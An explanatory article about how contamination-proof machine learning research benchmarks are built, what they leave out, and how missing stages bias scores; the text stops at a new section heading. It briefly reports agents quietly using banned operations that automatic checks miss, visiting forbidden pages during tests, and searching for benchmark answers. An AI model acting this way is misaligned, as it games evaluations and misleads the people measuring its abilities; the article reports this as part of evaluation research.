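# How making machine learning research tasks contamination-proof makes them artificial

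## What contamination-proof machine learning research tasks are

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build and train AI models. They develop new training methods, new model designs and better data, and run experiments to see whether these help. Since about 2024, companies and nonprofits have built tests of how much of this work AI systems can do by themselves, partly because systems that could do it would speed up the development of their own successors. The tests are given to agents, which are language models that run commands, write code and launch experiments without a human operating the computer.

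A contamination-proof task is a test problem with no public solution for the agent to remember or look up. In practice, tasks meet this standard to varying degrees. The measures that keep solutions out of reach also tend to make a task less like the research it is meant to represent.

### How a test runs

An evaluator gives the agent written instructions, usually some starting code, and a compute budget, which is a set number of hours on certain chips. The starting code sets the baseline, the method or score that the agent must improve on. The evaluator normally also has a reference solution, known to the task's builders, which shows that the task is possible and sets the upper end of the scoring scale. The agent works for hours or days, and then a program scores its submission.

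*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) defines each task by a problem, a dataset and a metric, and supplies no baseline code. Scores run from 0 for the weakest valid solution to 1 for the best published human result.

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts them into human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take skilled people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. The researchers reduced every attempt to success or failure (on RE-Bench, success meant reaching the average score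 of people who had worked for seven to nine hours) and fitted a curve for each model:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes in early 2025.

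People often misread the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task at that horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found the move from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

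METR's suite has also been running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. In March, METR (2026) noted that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and from May it labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

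### Contamination

A task is contaminated when its solution, or material close to it, is in the model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test.

Contamination through training is the older worry. Language models learn from a large share of the public web, which includes benchmarks and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this. The experimenters gave base models (models that have had only their first training on raw text) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions and answers from the same test set, none of which had been in its input. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the items along with their reference code, in one case including a typing error from the original.

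The experimenters then marked every leaked item wrong. The model's HumanEval score fell from 100 to under 4, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. The model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, so its real ability probably lies between the two averages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points when scored the same way, so leakage on this scale isn't inevitable.

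Research tasks leak differently from quiz questions and small programs. Many machine learning benchmarks borrow contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests agents on such contests, warns that forum discussions or even full solution code may have been in the models' training data. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), argues that contamination is most serious for tests of reproduction and discovery, because these take their targets from published papers. Sometimes the grading leaks too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when given a music task and prompted to list its instructions, stated four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test.

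Contamination can also happen during the test, when the agent searches the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels: the agent finds sites that host the benchmark, it finds the question or its source text, or it finds the question together with the answer. They worked mainly with medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84% of those for which it found only benchmark sites. Still, contamination inflated scores by at most 4%.

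It is unclear how well that figure applies to research tasks. Copying a training method takes more work than copying a letter from a multiple-choice key, but one good repository could reveal the solution to an entire task. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark that allowed web access, agents looked for raw files on GitHub in 4 of 210 trials and failed all four.

A high score on a published problem could reflect research skill or recall, and the score alone can't show which. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for evaluators, who can either use a solved problem and mostly measure retrieval, or use an unsolved one whose answer nobody can check.

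### Novel to the world, novel to the model

A problem is new to the world if nobody has solved it. A problem that somebody has solved can still be new to a particular model if the solution is not in that model's training data and the model cannot access it during the test.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) aims for tasks that are new to the model. It draws them from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026, after the latest developer-reported training cutoff among the tested models. Filters keep the agents from accessing the papers. *BioStudyBench* cautions, however, that dates alone do not establish that a model has had no earlier exposure. This novelty is also temporary, since the next generation of models may well train on the same papers.

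Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, sought tasks that were new to the world. They asked scientists with ties to US national laboratories to propose follow-up projects to their own papers that, as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published. The agents had full use of the internet because there was no answer on it to find. This also left the evaluators without an answer key, so they graded against conditions that the scientists wrote for each project.

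A task only has to be new to the model to rule out recall, so the evaluator can use one with a known answer to score against. But the evaluator then has to keep the agent away from that answer, usually by closing or filtering the web. One compromise is to write a new problem, solve it privately and publish neither the problem nor the solution. METR keeps about 85% of its suite unpublished.

### What the research itself is like

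In real research, someone has to decide which question is worth the next month and the next few thousand chip-hours before there is a task to work on. That person reads papers for ideas and to check whether theirs has already been tried, then modifies code that earlier researchers released. Often there is no metric to improve. About half of the projects in Lee and colleagues' set were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, and the hard part of these comes early, in working out what experiment would answer the question.

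Many machine learning experiments fail, and it is often hard to tell why. The idea may be bad, the implementation may have a bug, or the learning rate may be wrong for that idea. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model, describes weaker models treating their own crashes as proof that an idea was worthless. Stronger models revisited old negative results when the rest of the training recipe changed, and sometimes found that a trick that had failed before now helped.

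Researchers get much of the knowledge they use from colleagues. METR says its tasks leave out things that real work draws on, including previous conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with a code base. Kwa and colleagues add that realistic tasks are rarely scored automatically, and often involve other people or agents, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work.

### Turning a real question into a task

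An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors during training into small changes to its weights. The standard one for language models is AdamW. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimiser beats it.

How much a better optimiser speeds up training is still unsettled. Inventors of optimisers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned and compared ten optimisers, and found that the speedup from the strongest kind fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) identifies methods that beat AdamW only for some training durations.

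Published comparisons also contradict each other. The inventors of an optimiser called Lion found it better than AdamW, but the inventors of a rival optimiser found AdamW slightly better than Lion. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) plausibly suggests that people tune their own optimisers best. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline needs, from the learning rate to numerical precision. An accurate answer to the researcher's question may well be "yes, slightly, at this size, and it's probably not worth switching."

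Now suppose an evaluator wants to make a contamination-proof task out of it. The numbers below are invented.

1. The evaluator cuts off web access. Papers and repositories describe many optimisers, often with working code, and an agent that downloads the best of them has mostly shown that it can search. The agent loses the literature with it. It can't borrow a tested implementation or check whether its idea is old. Whatever the model remembers from training stays, of course.
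2. The evaluator writes the question: change the optimiser so that this model reaches a validation loss of 3.0 in as few training steps as possible. (Validation loss is the prediction error on data held back from training.) The agent no longer chooses what to study. It doesn't even choose what to count, though hours or memory might matter more than steps.
3. The evaluator makes sure that there is something to find. A task that defeats everyone separates no one, so the evaluator spends a few weeks developing an optimiser that needs 2,400 steps where AdamW needs 3,000, and keeps it secret as the reference solution. This removes the uncertainty about whether a gain exists. In the real project "no gain" is a legitimate finding. Here it scores zero, and an agent that suspects a solution exists has good reason to keep going after twenty failures.
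4. The evaluator changes the material. Remembered recipes might work unaltered on an ordinary setup, so strings from a made-up grammar replace web text, the model gets an odd architecture, and it shrinks to ten million parameters so that a run takes minutes. Real data and real scale are gone. Scale is exactly what the answer depended on in Wen and colleagues' comparison.
5. The evaluator hands the verdict to a script. It trains the agent's submission several times from random starting points that the agent can't influence, takes the number of steps *n*, and computes

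$$\text{score} = \frac{3000 - n}{3000 - 2400}$$

With 2,700 steps, the agent scores 0.5. Nobody has to judge whether AdamW was tuned fairly, whether the gain would hold up in a longer run, or whether a 10% saving justifies a more complicated method, although these judgements would be a large part of the work in the real project.

The example is invented, but it is close to a real experiment. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts in which 18 models, without internet access, tried to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter model. The agents knew that a better method existed. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap (564 of 690 steps).

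That test only partly follows step 4. The model is small, but the setup is public, and every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature, so recall could still explain part of the result. The company also says it is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would scale up.

### The four departures

The losses in the example fall under four departures from real research:

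- No literature: the agent can't read papers, search the web or reuse public code during the test.
- Guaranteed feasibility: the builders know that a solution exists, and the agent often knows it too.
- Invented or shrunken domains: artificial data, unfamiliar rules or very small models stand in for the real thing.
- Clean, self-contained scoring: the instructions hold everything the agent needs, including the question, and a program decides how well it did. Colleagues and context drop out here as well.

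Only the missing literature and the altered domains result directly from preventing contamination. Guaranteed feasibility and clean scoring are more indirect results. An evaluator who can't use published problems has to write new ones, and tends to write problems that they can solve and easily score. A test can therefore have some of these departures without the others. Lee and colleagues' projects keep the literature and have no known solution, but the agents still receive the question and the conditions for success in advance.

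## What task designers remove: evidence from the benchmarks' own documents

Benchmark builders usually publish their rules, and some openly state what those rules leave out. Eight benchmarks cover most of the designs in use, and they differ most obviously in where their problems come from.

METR wrote its own tasks for RE-Bench and HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). RE-Bench consists of machine learning problems, while HCAST also covers cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks alongside those from RE-Bench.

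Other builders adapt public competitions. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started *MLE-bench* with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They dropped any contest whose grading they couldn't reproduce. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) argue in *MLRC-BENCH* that Kaggle contests rarely demand new methods. They took seven competitions from machine learning conferences instead, on problems such as making a trained model forget particular data.

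The remaining benchmarks take their tasks from published papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the agent must write the code and reproduce the results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives the agent a paper's code with the paper's own method removed, and the agent must invent one that works as well. Lupidi and colleagues give their agents neither the paper nor any starting method. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses well-known public repositories, and the agent must improve on a classic technique.

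The table compares the eight designs. (A GPU is the type of chip on which most models train.)

| Benchmark, and who describes it | Source of the problem | Web or literature | Starting code | Known solution | Scale | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues | Written for the test | Unclear | A script or model in some tasks | Yes, people have done every task | 7 tasks of 8 human hours | Program: run time, loss or win rate |
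| HCAST, Kwa and colleagues | Written for the test | Some tasks point to the internet | Usually code, data and documentation | Yes, people have done every task | 97 tasks, 1 minute to 30 human hours | Program: 0 to 1 |
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | Kaggle contests | No viewing of solutions online | None | Yes, often public | 75 tasks, 24 hours on one GPU | Program: medals set by the human leaderboard |
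| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 2024 conference papers | Open web minus a blacklist for each paper | None, and the authors' code is off limits | Yes, the paper's results | 20 papers, 12 hours on one GPU | Language model applies a detailed marking scheme |
| MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | Conference competitions, 2022–2024 | Optional ideas from papers and top entrants | Reorganised competition code with a baseline | Yes, the top human entry | 7 tasks, mostly 5 hours on one GPU | Program: 0 for the baseline, 100 for the top human |
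| AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | Leaderboard records from papers | Pretrained models, with a local store ending in 2021 | No baseline, only the scoring script | Yes, hidden from the agent | 20 tasks, 24 hours on one GPU | Program: 1 for the published record |
| FML-bench, Zou and colleagues | Classic research problems | Unclear | Full public repository with a baseline | Room for improvement, no reference solution | 8 tasks, baseline runs under 2 hours | Program: best result on the test data |
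| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | 2025 conference papers | Filtered web and literature search | The paper's repository without its method | Yes, the hidden method | 5 tasks, 12–24 hours on one GPU | Program: the paper's own evaluation |

In every row, someone other than the agent chose the question, and in almost every row someone has also reached the result that sets the standard. FML-bench is a partial exception, but it deliberately picked baselines with room for improvement.

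Access to the literature varies more. Agents on ResearchGym can use Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and a web search limited to material from before October 2024. Garikaparthi and colleagues also blocked 160 addresses linked to the source papers. Starace and colleagues allow access to the web except for the original authors' code and other people's replications, and check the agents' logs afterwards. They found forbidden pages in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero. Both arrangements give agents considerable access to the literature, though not quite what a researcher has, since a date cutoff also hides unrelated recent work.

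### The seven RE-Bench tasks

As Kwa and colleagues list them, the RE-Bench tasks ask an agent to:

- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does (the score is the logarithm of the time it takes on 1,000 examples);
- write GPU code that computes running totals over 100 billion random inputs (again, the logarithm of the time);
- repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for words (loss on web text);
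- work out from small training runs how best to spend a larger compute budget (loss plus prediction error);
- build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation (loss on web text);
- turn the small version of GPT-2 into a chatbot (how often another model, Llama-3 8B, prefers its answers to those of two weaker versions);
- write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust (share of 175 unseen problems solved).

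Some of these are ordinary engineering jobs. Faster training code is valuable in any laboratory, and the speedup is easy to measure there too. Others use old models or add an artificial obstacle. The tasks focus heavily on language models, and Zhang and colleagues criticise RE-Bench for this narrowness. Starace and colleagues object that most of the tasks come with a scoring function that gives the agent an exact measure of how well it is doing, and that no such function could cover a whole research project.

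The task without division or exponentiation is the strangest of the seven. The agent may use only a limited set of operations from PyTorch, a software library for building models. A standard language model needs both of the missing operations. Its attention mechanism, which sets how much each word draws on the others, converts raw scores $x_i$ into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

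The layers that keep numbers inside the network at a stable size normally use division too, so the agent can't assemble the usual design. It has to find substitutes, train them and work out why they fail.

That preserves much of what makes designing a model hard. The data is real web text, many different solutions are possible, and the agent needs experiments to choose between them. The score is log(loss − 1.5), where lower is better, so small gains still count when the loss is close to 1.5. Cutting the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 improves the score as much as cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0, because both changes halve the distance to 1.5.

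The task leaves out the reason for the restriction. In a real project, division might be banned because, perhaps, a cheap chip handles it badly. The researcher could then ask how much accuracy the chip's users would give up, or whether a few divisions might be acceptable. Here the ban seems meant to stop the agent from reproducing a standard recipe. It only partly succeeds, because researchers have published versions of attention without softmax, and a model that remembers them has a head start. The scoring program can't fully enforce the ban either, though a colleague who read the code might well notice violations. Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes use forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that an automatic check misses, although this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

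The compute-budget task is closer to laboratory practice. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers train small models first, fit a curve (a "scaling law") and extrapolate. The agent must choose the hidden size, roughly the width of the network, and the number of training steps for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Its own experiments must stay below 10¹⁶ operations, so it has to extrapolate to more than 50 times the compute of its largest run. It must also predict the final model's loss, and its score is the loss its settings achieve plus its prediction error.

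The task still requires the agent to design informative experiments and commit to an answer it can't check first, but it doesn't preserve the scale of real research. By common rules of thumb (six operations per parameter per token, and twenty tokens per parameter), the target budget suits a model of about 65 million parameters, roughly half the size of the small model in Prime Intellect's speed contest. A laboratory would also have to decide whether to vary the data or the learning rate, and whether to trust the curve. A wrong forecast could make the laboratory waste weeks on an expensive run, while the agent would lose some points.

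### METR's account of its own tasks

Kwa and colleagues list five differences between real work and all the tasks in their suite, which includes RE-Bench and HCAST. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, have lax resource limits and take place in static environments. Single mistakes also rarely do lasting damage, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess. They explain that automatic scoring requires solutions to fit a format the program can read, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements.

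These differences probably don't matter equally for machine learning research. Someone running experiments on a reserved machine works in a fairly static environment anyway. Automatic scoring and lax resource limits seem more serious, because they spare the agent many of the decisions a researcher has to make. Kwa and colleagues included all five differences in their messiness ratings.

METR also selects tasks that need little context, because it wants units of work that a person can reliably finish within a time limit, and most tasks in the middle of a large project don't qualify. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. In their example, the maintainer of a software package with a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation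 would rather have a quick patch or a thorough repair.

This knowledge can save a lot of time. On a handful of issues from one of METR's internal repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. In research, the equivalent might be knowing which of last year's experiments failed for uninteresting reasons, or which internal test nobody trusts any more.

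Other builders write down the context an agent would otherwise have to work out. Starace and colleagues attach clarifications from the original authors to each paper, which saves the agent the usual guesswork of replication. Zou and colleagues supply the commands that run the experiments and suggest which files to change. In MLRC-Bench, one command runs everything and the agent may edit only one folder. Garikaparthi and colleagues write a short task description that includes a results table with blanks for the agent's method. A researcher starting on an unfamiliar repository could spend days gathering this information.

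### Which departures come from contamination

If models couldn't remember published solutions or find them online, benchmark designers could drop every rule that exists to prevent contamination. They must have other reasons for any rules they would still keep.

If contamination were not a concern, benchmark designers would drop the blacklists and search cutoffs. MLE-bench would also drop its plagiarism check, which disqualifies code that is more than 60% similar to any of the leading public notebooks. Garikaparthi and colleagues would not have to limit themselves to papers from 2025, and METR could publish its tasks. Odd restrictions like the ban on division would lose much of their purpose.

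Most of the other limits would stay, and many of them are there to save money. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and excluded theory, surveys, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. That left 90 papers, from which they picked five by hand. None of these filters concerns leaked answers, but together they remove most large-scale research and all purely theoretical research.

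The two-hour limit on baseline runs in FML-bench has a similar effect. Zou and colleagues wanted datasets hard enough to separate agents but cheap enough to use repeatedly, and chose several small, standard ones, such as CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and variants of MNIST (handwritten digits). METR prefers tasks that tolerate mistakes partly for financial reasons too. People paid to attempt less tolerant tasks would fail more often, so each completion time from a successful attempt would cost more.

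PaperBench offers a cheaper version of its test because the full one is expensive. One 12-hour run of OpenAI's o1 on a single paper cost about $400, and grading it cost another $66. In the cheaper version, the agent writes the code but nobody runs it, which cuts the grading cost by about 85% but also removes the experiments. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48).

Task designers also leave out research that can't be scored automatically. Zhang and colleagues skipped competitions that were judged qualitatively. Garikaparthi and colleagues required results that a program could verify. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their contests come with clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas in real AI research the problem may be vague, and finding the right data and metric is part of the work.

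Designers also choose automatic scoring largely because it costs less. Starace and colleagues instead developed a detailed marking scheme for each of 20 papers, working with one of the paper's authors. The schemes contain 8,316 individual requirements in total, and each took several weeks to develop. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the team used a language model, which agreed with human graders fairly well but not perfectly.

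Task designers impose other restrictions to make results reproducible. Garikaparthi and colleagues prepare the software in advance so that a missing package isn't mistaken for a failure of research ability. Lupidi and colleagues give every task the same hours and hardware, though they suspect that some tasks would have benefited from more. These choices are sensible for a fair comparison, but they also remove the debugging and budgeting that fill much of a researcher's week.

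A few restrictions define the task, so designers would keep them even for a model with no memory of the papers. Starace and colleagues ban the original authors' code because they want to measure whether an agent can build a project from nothing. ResearchGym has to withhold the paper's method because the agent's job is to find one.

By this account, contamination explains less of the artificiality than the optimiser example in the previous section might suggest. Tasks are usually small because of the budget. An evaluator could stop an agent from looking up one answer without removing the whole literature, but blocking everything is easier than maintaining a blacklist and reading the logs.

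Blacklists don't remove what a model has already learned, so a test meant to last for years needs either private problems or a steady supply of new ones. Zhang and colleagues plan to add new competitions as they appear and retire old ones once models do well on them.

### Contaminated, artificial, or both

An artificial task can still be contaminated. The contests in MLE-bench are tidy, but successful solutions to many of them are public. Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset of *Titanic* passengers. They gave up testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because its interface kept blocking the model's outputs as recitation.

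This apparent memorization didn't obviously raise scores at the time. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to disguise where they came from, and GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions. They also found no link between how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with a contest's web pages and how well the agent did in that contest. Both results concern one model from 2024, and Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that the same will hold for later models.

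FML-bench probably has a similar weakness. Researchers have published many improvements on classic methods for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so an agent that beats the baseline may be reproducing one from its training data. It is less clear whether AIRS-Bench has this problem. Lupidi and colleagues call it uncontaminated, and they don't tell the agent the record score or how it was achieved. But they drew the initial list of datasets from public leaderboards and kept those with a record published between 2020 and 2025. A model's training data may include the papers reporting those records, even if the task description doesn't mention them.

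PaperBench uses much more natural material, since the papers and their unresolved details are real, but its protection against contamination weakens with time. The original code for almost all of the papers is online. In 2025 Starace and colleagues thought that contamination most likely didn't affect the models of the day because the papers were so recent, but warned that it might affect future models. That warning is more relevant now that the papers are over two years old.

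METR's internal software issues show that a task can be both fresh and natural. They were recent problems that METR's staff had to fix, and Kwa and colleagues didn't select them for automatic checking. Maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's, from 0 for work that needed a fundamental redesign to 1 for work they could accept unchanged. Grading took an average of three and a half minutes per attempt, compared with tens of hours for a PaperBench submission. The issues were much smaller than a research paper, and the graders already knew the code.

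The set is tiny and tests software maintenance, not research. Still, METR got fresh problems without inventing any, because it had unpublished work of its own and people who could judge the results. A university group building a public benchmark may be unable to spare either.

### What these documents can't settle

Builders are less reliable when they describe each other's benchmarks. In their comparison table, Garikaparthi and colleagues credit their own benchmark, ResearchGym, with every desirable property, and Zou and colleagues do the same for theirs, FML-bench. Lupidi and colleagues class PaperBench among benchmarks that give agents less than an hour, although its agents had up to 12 hours. Builders' concessions about their own work are safer evidence, and both METR and Chan and colleagues concede a lot.

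An accurate description of a task can show what is missing, but not whether the missing part would have raised or lowered an agent's score, or by how much. ResearchGym, for example, keeps literature search and real research code, yet a GPT-5 agent beat the strongest baseline in only one of 15 runs. The task's rules alone can't show whether the agent would have done even worse without those resources.

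Testing how a change affects a task's difficulty is better than relying on intuition. Kwa and colleagues took an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the instructions less specific. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the report more often.

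## Reasoning about the direction of the bias

The rewritten document search in METR's suite became harder for people and easier for o1, so a more realistic task isn't always harder for an agent. To predict how a departure from real research will affect a score, one has to work out what the test has lost or gained. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, because school exams and job tests raise it too.

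### What a test can miss or add

Nobody can measure research ability directly, as one measures height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adopts the term. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw about the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick held that validity therefore belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. For example, a high score for speeding up a training script is good evidence that an agent can speed up training scripts, but weaker evidence that it can do research.

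Messick described two main threats to a test's validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge uses prose that weak readers can't follow. Irrelevant easiness makes them too high. One of his examples is a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece, which is effectively contamination. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which fine-tuned models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The wording of the questions probably revealed the answers.

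People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant easiness. If an agent finds a published optimiser and adapts it, a laboratory that wants its work done would call that good research practice, but someone who wants to know whether the agent can have new ideas would call it irrelevant easiness. Closing the web therefore corrects the test of new ideas but makes the laboratory's test too narrow.

Benchmark builders often leave this choice unstated. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Those papers date from 2024 or earlier, but newer agent benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026),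 Berndt, Ralph and colleagues examined the coding benchmarks that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation, seven report a pass rate, and only two state explicitly what ability it stands for. Berndt and colleagues don't call any of the benchmarks invalid, but they point out that passing tests doesn't show that an agent can work out requirements, design a system or review code.

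More tasks of the same kind won't necessarily help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a high score on tasks like RE-Bench's fits both "good at research" and "good at lowering a number that somebody else chose". Only a task on which the two descriptions predict different results can distinguish between them.

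### Leaving out a stage

A test that is too narrow can err in either direction. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher chooses a worthwhile question, runs the experiments properly and judges the results correctly. The numbers below are invented success rates for each stage.

| Stage | AI | Human | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Executing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
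| Judging | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Whole project (the product) | 0.135 | 0.336 | 0.40 |

On whole projects, the AI succeeds 40% as often as the human. If an evaluator supplies the question and has a program judge the result, the test measures only execution, and the AI appears to be 1.29 times as good as the human.

If $r$ stands for the AI's success rate divided by the human's, then

$$r_{\text{project}} = r_{\text{choose}} \times r_{\text{execute}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$$

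The execution-only test measures only $r_{\text{execute}}$. It overstates the AI's ability relative to people when $r_{\text{choose}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$ is below 1, as it is here (0.31), and understates it when that product is above 1. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether AI systems are worse than people at the missing stages, which the test does not measure.

Removing a stage can never lower the absolute score, meaning the success rate without any human comparison, because that score is a product of success rates and none of them can exceed 1. In the example, the AI's score rises from 0.135 to 0.9 and the human's from 0.336 to 0.7. Real tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, one agent wrote programs that ran without errors 92.2% of the time but completed only 32.4% of the tasks correctly.

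### Do the stages multiply?

A study of human researchers offers some support. Zener (1968) describes how the physicist William Shockley counted the papers that staff at large laboratories published over four years. More than a third published nothing, and a small fraction wrote most of the papers. Shockley concluded that productivity is the product of several nearly independent factors. Multiplying factors does produce such lopsided distributions, since a person who is slightly better at everything ends up far ahead. But other mechanisms also produce them (successful researchers get more money and assistants, for instance), and Shockley compared people rather than the stages of a project.

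More direct evidence comes from SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems that experts have divided into parts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the 288 parts and 4.6% of the 65 whole problems. A problem has about 4.4 parts on average. If success on each part were independent of success on the others, the model should have solved about

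$$0.26^{4.4} \approx 0.3\%$$

of the whole problems. It did more than ten times better than that. When the evaluators supplied scientific background, it solved 35.4% of the parts and 12.3% of the problems, and independence would predict about 1%. Problems with only one or two parts account for some of the excess. The rest suggests that successes cluster, presumably because a model that understands a problem gets several of its parts right.

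Clustering weakens the calculation's conclusion but doesn't reverse it. If clustering were as strong as possible, any project that succeeded at the hardest stage would succeed at the others too. The whole-project success rate would then be the lowest number in each column, 0.3 for the AI and 0.6 for the human, and the ratio would be 0.50 instead of 0.40. Even if only the AI's successes clustered, the ratio would be 0.89, still well below 1.29.

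Scores from separate benchmarks for choosing and executing can't simply be multiplied, because the execution benchmark uses questions that its builders chose well. The calculation requires the agent's success rate at executing its own ideas, which may be vaguer or harder to carry out. Reynolds points out more generally that two well-supported inferences don't automatically form a well-supported chain. He gives the example of legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

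Fast repetition is a more serious problem for the multiplication. An agent that executes quickly could try five ideas in the time a person tries one. The chance that at least one of the five is worthwhile is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, and the whole-project rate becomes 0.83 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.37, slightly above the human's 0.34. This assumes that the agent judges five results as reliably as one, which is doubtful because it has to pick out a good result among several bad ones. It also assumes that there is enough compute for five experiments. There usually is with a ten-million-parameter model, but not when each run occupies a large share of a laboratory's chips. The multiplication is therefore most trustworthy for research that needs a lot of compute, which benchmarks also leave out.

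Messick recommended that a scoring rule reflect how the underlying processes combine. Averages can violate this badly. Averaging the three stages in the example gives 0.57 for the AI and 0.70 for the human, a ratio of 0.81, which conceals most of the gap. AstaBench, a suite of scientific research tasks, scores its end-to-end projects both by individual steps and by whole projects completed. A control program that runs no experiments gets partial credit for steps but completes no projects.

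### Taking away a resource

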